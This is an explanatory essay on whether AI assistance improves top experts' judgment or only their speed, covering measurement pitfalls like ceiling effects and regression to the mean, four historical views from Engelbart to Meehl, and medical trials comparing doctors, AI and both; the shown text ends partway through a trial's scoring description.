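# Does AI Assistance Raise the Ceiling of Expert Judgment, or Only Its Speed?

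## What it would mean to raise the ceiling of expert judgment

Expert judgment is the ability of trained people to reach sound conclusions where no rule settles the answer, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a lawyer decides how broadly to word a patent claim. Its ceiling is the quality that the best performers in a field reach, which differs from the average quality of the field's work and from the time the work takes. Many professionals now use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, and experimenters have repeatedly found that people who use them produce more or better work than people who don't. Those findings don't establish whether the best people judge any better than before, because the average can rise a lot without any improvement at the top.

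Whether AI raises the ceiling of expert judgment matters for the supervision of AI itself. As AI systems improve, the work people have to check moves closer to the limit of what any human expert can assess. One proposed remedy is amplified oversight, which some researchers call scalable oversight. It uses AI to help people supervise AI, including systems that exceed human experts. For this to work, AI has to improve the judgment of supervisors who are already good. If it only makes them faster, they can check more output but will probably still miss the subtle errors they missed before. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that what top performers can do without AI matters too, because AI makes errors on tasks beyond its capabilities and catching those errors takes human expertise.

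### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

"AI raises the ceiling" can mean that top performers do better with AI than without it, that a top performer and an AI together beat the AI working alone, or that top performers become more skilled themselves. A trial can support any one of these claims and refute another.

The standard terms, augmentation and synergy, come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical synthesis of earlier experiments. Augmentation means that a human with AI does better than the human alone, and synergy means that the pair also does better than the AI alone. In one experiment the paper describes, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% of the time with an AI's advice. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so the advice produced augmentation of 14 percentage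 points but no synergy.

A person improves on an AI's accuracy only by correcting more of its errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. If a reviewer fixes six of its errors but overturns nine of its correct answers, the pair gets 77 right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) bases its formal account of synergy on people and AI correcting each other's mistakes.

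Most comparisons use the average participant, which further complicates measuring the ceiling. If the AI scores 80, the average participant 70 and the best participant 90, a human-AI pair that scores 85 beats the AI and the average participant but does worse than the best participant alone.

Unaided skill is how well a person performs without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates a person's immediate output with AI from the change in what that person can do without it, and argues that much of the apparent disagreement about AI and skill comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other. A trial with patent lawyers shows that the two can differ. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly gave some of 133 lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, and access improved the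 quality of their drafts. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that on a later review task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool showed stronger judgment than seniors who had not, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. The junior result is uncertain because only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them in the comparison group. "Senior" meant seven or more years in practice, a much broader group than the top of the profession.

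Each claim therefore needs its own set of study arms, the conditions under which researchers measure performance. The four arms are human alone, AI alone, both together, and a later test without AI.

| Claim about top performers | Comparison that tests it | Arms needed |
|---|---|---|
| They do better with AI than without it | Both together against human alone | Human alone; both together |
| The pair beats the AI | Both together against AI alone, and for synergy against human alone as well | Human alone; AI alone; both together |
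| Their unaided skill rises | Later scores of people who used AI against those of people who did not | Human alone over the same period; both together; later test without AI |

The last row calls for a group that works without AI for the whole period, because people also improve through ordinary practice. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first test and the last. A score earned with AI also cannot replace the later test. In the same experiment, participants who used AI in the middle phase did worse on their own afterwards than their middle-phase scores suggested, while those who had not used it did better. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so this contrast is better evidence that assisted scores can mislead than of how much harm AI use does.

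For supervision, the most useful later test would measure how well people can check work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sets out a protocol for measuring how well people verify claims after AI help has ended.

Most studies lack at least one arm. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis of experiments with generative AI, includes 1,955 measured effects, but only 171 came with a test of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten cannot be used to test for synergy. The later test could show whether experts' skill has changed, but the studies that use it mostly leave experts out. According to Fan, the controlled studies that measure unaided skill enrol mostly students and novices, while records of AI use by skilled workers do not measure what those workers can do without it.

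Many trials instead report compression, a narrowing of the gap between weak and strong performers when both use AI. Compression alone doesn't show whether the strong improved, because the gap narrows if everyone improves and the weak improve more, but also if the strong get worse. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) summarizes a well-known experiment with management consultants in which those who started in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the top half by about 17%. The gap closed somewhat and the stronger half still gained, though the top half includes many consultants who are not among the firm's best.

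*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) suggests that AI would not raise the ceiling on routine tasks, because it moves novices towards a level of competence that experts already have. An expects the gap between novices and experts to widen on tasks that demand hard judgment, but concedes that few experiments compare the two kinds of task directly.

### Speed, quality and what people believe about their own work

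A tool can shorten a task without improving the result. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them, and graded the work without knowing who had used the model. Quality rose only slightly and inconsistently, while the gains in speed were large and consistent. A single "productivity" score combining speed and quality would have shown a moderate improvement and hidden this difference.

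People can also trade speed and quality against each other. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators and found that AI sped up the early gains in quality but sharply reduced the return on continued effort. In response, a significant number of the illustrators accepted a worse final picture to save time. A study that recorded only time would have counted their choice as an improvement. It would also miss any gain in judgment by an expert who spent the saved hour on a second look at the problem, because the total time would not change.

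An average pooled across studies cannot show whether the ceiling has moved if it combines gains in speed with gains in accuracy and creative quality. In their 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues convert every outcome to a common scale and flip the sign of measures such as completion time, so that a positive number always means better performance. This lets them calculate a grand average, but they warn that the common scale does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions.

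Experts' own reports are an unreliable measure of whether AI has improved their judgment, though collecting them would be much easier than testing. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI help finished with about 27 of 64 discs on average, against about 22 for people without help. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage, yet they still rated their own success higher than the comparison group rated theirs. Among those who had used the AI, people who scored higher with it tended to score somewhat lower without it (a correlation of about −0.31).

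*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests this is because the quality of a person's output is a fair guide to their competence when they work without tools, but with AI, part of the competence sits in the system and the person sees only the finished product. The paper describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model raised people's scores on problems in the style of the US law school admission test, but people still misjudged how well they had done. Experience doesn't always prevent such errors. An cites a trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI but thought they had been faster.

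### How top scorers can seem to gain nothing

Even a trial with the right arms and blind grading can misread its best participants, for two statistical reasons.

The first is that a test has a maximum score. On a diagnostic test of 50 cases, a doctor who gets 30 right alone can gain up to 20 with AI, while a doctor who gets 48 right can gain only two. If AI enables both to solve much harder cases than before, the test will still show a large benefit for the weaker doctor and almost none for the stronger one. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, where "ceiling" means the test's maximum score, not the limit of the doctors' ability.

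A capped scale can also look like compression, because high scorers who differ from one another all get the same score. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a paper on differences in mental performance across adult life, demonstrates the effect of a cap with simulated scores. Recording every value above 33 as 33 made the measured average too low and badly distorted the variance, the usual measure of spread.

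Rescaling the scores is a partial remedy. In their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues note that improvements usually get harder near 100% accuracy, and suggest a measure that stretches the upper end of the scale. The logit, a common choice, is the logarithm of the odds of being right. On that scale, a move from 90% to 95% counts for as much as a move from 50% to about 68%. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, included this transformation in their simulations of how standard statistical tests behave on data with ceiling or floor effects. But rescaling can't show how doctors would have done on harder cases that the test left out. A test of whether the best doctors have improved needs to include cases that they get wrong.

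Relative ratings can also hide a rise in the ceiling. Yao describes research on chess in which training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. Contests ban computers, so the ratings reflect unaided skill. But they measure players against one another, so if the leading players had all improved by a similar amount, their results against each other would barely have shown it.

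The other trap is regression to the mean. Any test score mixes stable ability with luck, such as which cases came up. People with very high scores tend to have had good luck as well as high ability, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm scores, who on average score closer to the mean on the final exam although they have become no less able.

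The size of the drop depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. In the simplest model,

expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average).

With a reliability of 0.6 and no change in skill, someone who scores 20 points above average on the first test should score about 12 above on the second, and someone who scores 20 below should score about 12 below. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* states that this shift toward the average grows as scores get more extreme and as reliability falls.

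Now suppose researchers test everyone once without AI, then again with an AI that adds exactly 8 points to each person's score. The top scorers started 20 points above the original average and would have fallen to 12 above it without AI, so the extra 8 points bring them back to 20 and they appear to have gained nothing. The bottom scorers started 20 below and would have risen to 12 below, so they reach 4 below and appear to have gained 16. The gap between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 24. A reader would conclude that AI helps only weak scorers, even though it helped everyone equally.

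A control group solves most of this. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* describes how a placebo group does so in medicine. For experts, the control group takes both tests without AI, and its top scorers drop by the same 8 points. Comparing top scorers who had AI with top scorers who did not then recovers the true benefit. This control matters in practice because in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), even participants who worked without a language model showed the familiar pattern, in which those who had started lowest gained the most. A better first measurement also helps. Averaging two equally good tests with independent errors raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and reduces the expected drop for someone 20 points above average from 8 points to 5.

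### Old trials and new models

Much of the published evidence concerns AI far weaker than what experts can use in late 2026. The consulting experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* is typical. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 knowledge workers using GPT-4, first circulating the results in 2023 and publishing the journal version in 2026. The experiments in the 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most used systems that do not generate text.

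They used AI agents for nearly all of their 2026 synthesis, running on models that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed, and extracted the numbers from 420 of them. An agent built on a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, then rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is skilled research work that people had to do for the 2024 version.

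The age of a trial affects the three claims differently. A stronger model can help a top performer more, so a trial that found no augmentation among experts using GPT-4 is weak evidence about experts using today's models. Synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI improves, because the pair must beat a higher score from the AI alone. The effect on unaided skill is unclear, because a better tool can explain more but can also leave its user with less to practise.

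## Four views of what AI does for experts

People who argue about AI and expertise mostly defend one of four positions. The extension view is that AI lets the best minds solve problems they couldn't solve before. The levelling view is that it lifts weaker performers to a standard the best already meet, and saves everyone time. The erosion view is that working with AI weakens the judgment people need to use it safely. The replacement view is that once AI outperforms people at a task, their corrections mostly make its work worse. The extension, erosion and replacement views are decades older than ChatGPT, and come from arguments about computer displays, control rooms and statistical formulas respectively.

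### AI extends the best minds

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out the extension view in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), long before personal computers existed. He wanted to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. That meant finding faster and better solutions, but also solving problems that had seemed insoluble, which is a claim about the ceiling. The people he hoped to help included diplomats, attorneys and scientists.

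Engelbart observed that nobody solves a complex problem by mental ability alone. A mind can take only small steps, and people solve large problems because their culture gives them tools, language and methods that break the problems into such steps. He treated the trained person and these aids as a single system. He concluded that native intelligence probably doesn't set the limit on what a professional achieves, and that redesigning the rest of the system could raise that limit considerably.

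One of his examples shows how working faster could also improve the quality of the work. He imagined a writing machine that lets an author copy passages from old drafts by running a stylus over them. Copying is clerical, but an author who can quickly reorder a draft can start by writing down thoughts in any order, follow more complicated trains of thought, and use methods that were once too laborious. If Engelbart was right, a trial that gives experts a new tool for one afternoon will miss much of its benefit, because they have had no time to reorganize their work around it.

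Engelbart also describes an architect working at a screen with a computer he calls a "clerk". The clerk draws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect thinks up the layouts and judges the results, but current AI systems often propose the design or diagnosis themselves. Engelbart's reasoning supports tools that let experts see and try more, but gives less support to tools that provide the conclusion.

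Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" on the understanding that the whole system becomes more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stays the same. So he promised augmentation, but did not claim that working with a computer "clerk" would make an architect better at designing without it. He also did not need to ask whether the two together would outperform the computer alone, since the computer could not design a building.

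In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, start from the premise that people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses, so combining them should in principle check AI output better than either can alone. They accept that people find it harder to add value when the AI is better overall. Part of their answer is hybridization, which combines separate human and AI judgments by rule.

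Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a human reviewer gets 79. On the 20 cases where the AI is least confident, it gets 12 right and the reviewer gets 15. If the reviewer decides those 20 and the AI decides the rest, they get 93 right. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can therefore still improve the result, provided that the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its errors and the reviewer doesn't get the same cases wrong.

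In medicine, the extension view is close to official policy. The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence", and its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop." The association bases its case on the parts of a doctor's work beyond diagnosis, such as balancing competing risks and fitting a decision to a patient's goals. According to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), by his opponents Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, the physician Robert Wachter expects the highest tier of care to come from doctors aided by AI, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". *Beyond autonomy*, an article in a radiology journal, likewise argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, though it warns that experts may defer to a machine even when their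 first judgment was correct.

### AI raises the floor and saves time

The economist David Autor makes the most hopeful case for the levelling view in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). He argues that valuable expertise passed from artisans to a broad workforce and then to a small elite of professionals, and that AI could now spread it again. With AI's help, people with foundational training could make some of the high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. Important services would become cheaper, and inequality might fall. Autor calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible", because the outcome depends on institutions as well as technology.

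A nurse with an AI adviser still has to notice when the advice doesn't fit the patient, which someone without foundational medical training probably couldn't do. Autor therefore proposes widening the group of people who can do expert work, but not opening it to everyone.

This doesn't rule out improvement among the best performers, so the claim that they have the least to gain needs a further argument. One such argument is that AI models learn largely from what skilled people have written and done, so their advice tends to resemble good existing practice. A mediocre lawyer who follows it moves towards the standard of a good one, while an excellent lawyer is reminded of things she already knew and finishes earlier. If this is right, we should expect the compression that many trials report.

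That argument depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that the AI's judgment is no better than the best human's. A system that passes that level can help top experts too. The second is that top performers are consistent. Even an excellent radiologist has bad days, and a less skilled AI could still catch a mistake she made when tired.

Saving experts time is also more valuable than "only speed" implies. If a specialist can handle twice as many cases at the same standard, twice as many patients get care near the ceiling of expert judgment, even though the ceiling hasn't risen.

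### AI erodes the judgment it depends on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft cockpits.

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they know how to automate. The operators do what is left, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

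Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around its target. An experienced operator who spends long enough only watching may become an inexperienced one. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing what happens. Operators who only watch also lose touch with the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably needs more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong.

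Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a system where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when the two disagree.

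Finally, the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems depended on those people's skills, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

She suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on simulators, though she noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also suggested that designers could make the computer decide at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even when that is less efficient.

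Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to a doctor or lawyer using AI. They usually have more time than a plant operator in an emergency, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit on attention also matters less for someone actively working through a case. Her points about skills fading, the impossibility of checking the computer's decisions, and the next generation not acquiring the skills apply much better. She also anticipated AI advisers, writing that someone who follows a computer's advice is "getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

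Recent writers have applied Bainbridge's argument more widely. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take an irony in her sense to be a solution that makes its problem worse, and apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation. That is awkward for Bainbridge, whose own remedies relied on training and design. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software developer's essay, applies her paper to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches for problems.

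### Once AI is better, human judgment mostly adds error

The replacement view began with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether trained clinicians or statistical rules better predict what will happen to people. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training or education, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis.

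The rules were crude. In one parole study, a researcher counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner were linked to success or failure on parole. In another study, a clerk with two numbers for each student predicted first-term university marks about as well as counsellors who had the same two numbers, additional test scores and an interview.

One study in the book suggests why. Skilled readers of case files rated specific features of each client's first interview, and a rough formula that combined their ratings predicted the client's later progress moderately well (a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample). The readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance, so they could see what mattered in a case but could not combine it into an accurate prediction.

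In the study closest to today's question, 14 counsellors predicted the marks of 543 new students. A formula had a smaller average error than they did. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

Meehl was more careful than some of his followers. He wrote that the studies didn't yet justify a sweeping generalization and that he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were. Only five of the studies scored clinicians individually. He doubted that a comparison with the best clinician would change the overall result much, and pointed out that the apparent best might just be the luckiest of several equally mediocre guessers, another example of regression to the mean. He also believed that clinicians have powers that are almost impossible to duplicate, because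 they are the same kind of organism as their clients, but he thought straight prediction was a poor place to show those powers.

Later reviews have mostly supported Meehl. His 1996 preface cites a synthesis of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which found clinicians' informal judgment more accurate than a statistical method. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work that shares his title, found that the literature still strongly favoured statistical prediction. These comparisons are limited because someone had already decided what to predict and what to record, and experts spend a good part of their time on those decisions.

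Emanuel and colleagues extend the argument to AI doctors. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Emanuel told Southwick, in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), that when an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors.

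The arithmetic is on Emanuel's side. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the share of its errors that the doctor fixes. The doctor improves on the AI only if

share of correct AI answers wrongly overturned < *h* × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

Suppose the doctor fixes half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor can wrongly change up to one in eight of its correct answers without lowering overall accuracy. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the limit is about one in 2,000, and few people are disciplined enough to stay within it. However, the formula counts every error equally. A doctor could lower the AI's accuracy and still help patients if the rare good corrections prevent deaths and the bad ones only lead to a repeated blood test.

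The medical argument has other gaps, some of which its authors acknowledge. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors, and that almost all of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated encounters. The cardiologist Eric Topol calls the claim of superiority unproven for that reason. The physician Sumant Ranji adds that better scores on measurable tasks don't always mean better care (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*). Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. But the question also troubles doctors without such ties, including one quoted in Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, who has not worked with AI companies and wonders when it will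 be time to "get out of the way and let a computer take over".

Topol holds a milder version of the replacement view. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes his proposal with the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar that AI handle some scans alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he favors this because radiologists who read scans with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. Neither mistake can happen when the radiologist or the AI reads a scan alone.

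### Which views can be true together

The levelling and erosion views can both be true, over different time scales. An AI tool might improve a junior lawyer's drafts this week and leave her less able to draft alone in five years. Her firm would see only the improvement, because all the work it measures includes the AI's help. Erosion would eventually undermine Autor's proposal, which relies on people with foundational training. If Bainbridge is right, people retain that training only through practice, and the AI would now be doing the work that gave them practice.

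The erosion and replacement views both expect automation to weaken experts' skills, but they lead to opposite advice. Emanuel and colleagues cite deskilling as a reason to expect AI's lead over doctors to grow, and their doubts that humans can correct AI are close to Bainbridge's point about the impossible task. Bainbridge wanted more practice and machines that people can follow, whereas Emanuel and colleagues would take doctors out of some decisions entirely. Emanuel concedes that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. Those doctors would need to stay in practice, which is the training problem Bainbridge described.

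Levelling and replacement appeared together in the study of 14 counsellors. Those who predicted poorly did as well as the good predictors once they could use the formula's table, but using the formula alone was probably still the better choice.

The extension and replacement views conflict only when they concern the same task at the same time. AI might do better alone on routine scans and better with a specialist on unusual ones, and as AI improves, it can stop needing the specialist for some tasks. The practical proposals have already converged. Rajpurkar and Topol divide cases between people and AI to stop each from spoiling the other's work, and Jain and colleagues do much the same to find the cases where people still help.

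Extension is also compatible with erosion, since Engelbart's architect could design better buildings than ever and still be unable to work well without the clerk. Extension is hardest to reconcile with levelling, because the two lead to different predictions about how the best people will perform on the hardest problems.

### Where the views part

Five disagreements remain that evidence could settle.

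| Question | Extension | Levelling | Erosion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do top performers gain? | Yes, including on problems they could not solve before | Mostly time | Perhaps at first | Mainly by following the AI |
| Can a person who is weaker than the AI add anything? | Yes, where the two make different errors | Only with foundational training | Only while the person's skill lasts | Rarely on the same task |
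| Do experts catch the AI's errors? | Often, with well-designed help | If they know the field well enough | Less and less | Too few to make up for the good answers they overturn |
| Does unaided skill survive? | Not promised | Assumed for the basics | Not without deliberate practice | It matters mainly when the AI is unavailable |
| Does human oversight keep up with AI? | Yes, if AI helps the overseers too | Up to the level of today's experts | No, because the overseers lose practice | Not by reviewing decisions one at a time |

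The extension view would be in doubt if leading experts had good tools and months to adapt to them but still solved no harder problems than before. The levelling view would be in doubt if, in a trial with difficult enough cases, the strongest participants gained the most in quality.

People who hold the erosion view would struggle to explain it if experts who had used AI for years judged as well without it as comparable colleagues who had never used it. The senior patent lawyers whose unaided judgment was stronger after three months with a drafting tool are some evidence against the view. But three months is too short to show what happens over a career, and those lawyers had learned their trade before the tool arrived. Studying people who trained with AI from the start would be a more demanding test.

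The replacement view could still hold if hybridization succeeds, because a rule that sends a few cases to people still has the AI decide the rest alone. It would be much harder to defend if people who were less accurate than an AI could see all of its answers, choose for themselves which to overrule, and reliably score higher than the AI did.

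## Doctors working with AI

To diagnose a patient, a doctor collects evidence, lists the possible explanations (the differential diagnosis) and picks tests to distinguish between them. Researchers can test most of this with a written case, or vignette, by scoring doctors with AI, doctors without it, and the AI alone. These trials fairly consistently find that AI can improve doctors' answers, but they have not yet shown that doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

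### Three trials with GPT-4

Much of the later work responds to a surprising result from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. Just over half of the 50 were fully qualified doctors (attendings), and the rest were still training in a specialty (residents). For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know who had used AI.

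The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was 16 points above the unassisted doctors after adjustment. The interval for that gap is also wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the researchers ran the model only three times on six cases.

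Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, although GPT-4 could score 92% by itself. Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors asked it the wrong way. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while 29 of the 50 doctors had never used such a chatbot or used one less than once a month.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial of 92 doctors, tested management, or deciding what to do for a patient. These decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a 2-centimetre lump in the lung, a doctor might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return, but only repeat the scan for one with a short life expectancy. The participants, nearly three quarters of them attendings, worked through five cases, receiving information in stages.

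Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. Part of the doctors' gain may reflect thoroughness more than judgment. Those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for answer length cut the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. The marking scheme rewarded good suggestions without penalising bad ones, which favours long lists.

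*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring from the trial of 50 doctors, but changed how doctors worked with the AI. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticize each proposed diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and 43 answered first and then consulted it. Average scores were 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically different from either group.

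| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnosis, 50 doctors (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*: management, 92 doctors (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues: diagnosis, 70 clinicians (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

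Unaided doctors scored about the same in both diagnostic trials, as did the AI alone, so the new interface is the most likely reason that doctors gained more from AI in the later trial. Doctors in the earlier trial had to think of what to ask the AI, whereas in the later one the AI received the whole case and doctors had to confront each disagreement with it. But the later trial, by Everett and colleagues, had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, and its participants had used AI more than those in the earlier trial, so practice may explain some of the difference.

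The order of opinions made little difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the AI copied the doctors who went first, and so could not correct their lists. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had.

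The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who then consulted the AI, so their improvement to 82% includes any gain they would have made by looking at the case again without it. Comparing that baseline with the AI-first group avoids this problem.

Most of the benefit came from avoiding poor answers. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after they consulted the AI in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In 61 cases the doctor already had full marks before seeing the AI's opinion, so the score could not rise. These results fit the levelling view, but the cases were too easy for the results to be strong evidence against the extension view.

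### Stronger models raise the bar for the pair

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave several of these cases to o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its median score on the management cases was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it. To show synergy on these cases, a doctor working with o1-preview would have to score above 89%, rather than the 42% a doctor working with GPT-4 had to beat.

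GPT-4 scored 92% on the six diagnostic cases and o1-preview later scored 97%, so these cases no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two attending physicians each proposed diagnoses at three points, using the written information available at the time. When patients first arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, and the two doctors did so in 55% and 50%. When patients were admitted to a ward, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 79% and 70%. o1's lead was largest at arrival, when the least information was available. The graders could rarely tell which answers came from the AI.

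Two attendings at one hospital are too few to show much about the best diagnosticians. The task was also narrower than emergency medicine. The engineer Gustavo Carneiro pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that it involved second opinions, not treatment decisions in real time. In another of the paper's experiments, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

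The management result has also drawn criticism. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the commentator allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided doctors does not clearly show that the model is better. That seems fair, because the marking scheme rewards long lists. The emergency results are harder to explain this way, because the graders were looking for one correct diagnosis.

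Model performance also varies by task. *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the 21 models tested did relatively well on final diagnoses and management but struggled with differential diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors working with o1, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since expanded) includes a trial that paired doctors with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The trial enrolled 101 attendings in general practice fields, who wrote plans for cases based on real questions doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked.

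The scoring penalized both bad recommendations and missing ones. It used the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. The researchers gave more weight to actions with more serious consequences. Leaving that aside, a plan with 90% precision and 50% recall would score 64%. If the doctor added more suggestions and reached 85% precision and 75% recall, the score would rise to 80%.

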